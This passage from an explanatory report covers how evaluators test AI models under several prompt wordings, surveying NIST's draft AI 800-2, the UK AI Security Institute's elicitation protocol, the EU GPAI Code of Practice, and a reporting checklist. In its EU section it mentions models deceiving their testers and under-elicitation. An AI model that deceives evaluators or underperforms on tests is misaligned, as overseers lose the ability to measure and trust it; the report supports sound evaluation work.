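This takes 1,200 responses, while testing all 16 wordings on all 175 questions would take 2,800. It works best when some wordings are clearly bad. The last four may score too similarly to rank, in which case the evaluator can use any of them. The evaluator still needs to score the chosen wording on questions that weren't used to select it.

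### Official guidance and who must follow it

Most of the official guidance on prompts is voluntary. In its guide for third-party evaluators who run automated tests, the Network advises them to record every setting they try, why they discard any of them, and how each change affects the results. It also recommends running several trials per question and using a power analysis, a calculation like the one above, to decide how many questions to use. The guide doesn't set a minimum number of prompts or cover how to interpret the results.

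The United States has a similar document in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version since, and the guidance would be voluntary.

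The NIST AI 800-2 draft warns that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes further and recommends measuring this variation by running each task several times and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. A study of 14 models by the same researchers, with five runs per task, found that trivial changes of wording could make AI agents fail. That evidence concerns agents and rewording, so it doesn't show how much a change of reasoning strategy affects accuracy on exam questions.

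The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* for its own staff. Under the protocol, researchers should set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data out of development. The institute's researchers also report negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The protocol isn't binding outside the institute, but the institute encourages others to adopt similar practices.

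Under the UK protocol, researchers should also try every prompting technique that could improve performance, including chain-of-thought. This wide search suits the institute's goal of finding the upper limit of a model's abilities. Evaluators can still choose a small set of prompts in advance if they search on development questions and fix the final prompts before the test.

The strongest duty is in the European Union. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign the safety chapter to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their model evaluations. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Their methods must minimize the risk of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers. Prompt engineering is one of the examples, along with tools, fine-tuning and changes to the amount of computing the model can use. At a minimum, the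 companies must match:

- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study
- the conditions in which they expect customers to use it, such as equivalent tools and software

A test of dangerous capabilities that used only a default prompt would probably fall short of this, because someone trying to misuse the model could easily try other prompts. But Appendix 3 doesn't require companies to test a fixed number of prompts or report a score for each. The Code's glossary mentions statistical power and varying "the strength of prompts" only as examples of how a company might show that its results are accurate.

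The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The EU's AI Act requires those companies to evaluate their models whether or not they sign the Code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way.

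Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment a company carries out before putting a model on the market. Lighter tests at other times don't have to meet it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026, and the safety margins companies apply when judging risk must allow for under-elicitation.

### What to report

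Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers and found that many leave out basic test conditions. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, and they want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items: the exact model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. A separate specification for the checklist bases its rule on the model version and the date of testing instead, and they haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

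The prompting strategy is on the full list but isn't one of the three essential items. That is defensible for a general standard, since the reasoning mode usually affects scores more, but it is not enough for a study of prompt sensitivity. The first five items below are based on VERSIO-AI, and the last four cover what a reader needs to judge a comparison of prompts.

- The exact model version, the provider and the dates of testing
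- What the score is supposed to represent, such as maximum capability or ordinary use
- The reasoning mode and effort level
- The full text of every strategy prompt, including those that the evaluator tried and dropped
- The sampling settings and the number of responses per question
- Which questions served for development, and what the evaluator decided in advance
- The accuracy under each prompt, and its difference from the default on the same questions, with confidence intervals
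- How often the model followed each prompt, and how many responses were refusals, reached the length limit or contained no readable answer
- The tokens and cost for each prompt

The token counts help show whether a prompt raised accuracy only by making the model reason for longer.

### Is it worth the cost?

The main objection to testing several prompts is the cost. Testing four prompts takes four times as many responses as testing one, and the strongest models are expensive to run at their highest effort levels. The Network acknowledges that third-party evaluators often have limited resources, and considers it an open question which practices these evaluators should prioritize.

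For ordinary benchmarks, an evaluator who already draws repeated responses can test four prompts for about the same price. For example, drawing eight responses to each GPQA Diamond question under the default prompt takes 1,584 responses, the same number as drawing two under each of four prompts. The cost will rise if some strategies produce longer responses.

The default score loses little precision from this change. Suppose a model scores 80%, and random variation among its responses to the same question accounts for 0.06 of the total variance of 0.16. Reducing the default prompt's responses from eight per question to two then raises the standard error of the default score from 2.3 points to 2.6, and the evaluator learns how the model does under three other prompts.

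This reply doesn't work for evaluations where a single attempt is expensive, such as the $1,000 test in which an agent published an iPhone app. The evaluator can then compare prompts on a few cheaper tasks of the same kind, or run the test once and describe the result as one attempt under one prompt.

Sometimes testing more prompts can't change the decision. If a company needs a score of at least 60% and a model reaches 90% with the prompt its customers will use, the company doesn't need to try others. Testing more prompts is most useful when two models have similar scores or when a score is just on the safe side of a threshold.
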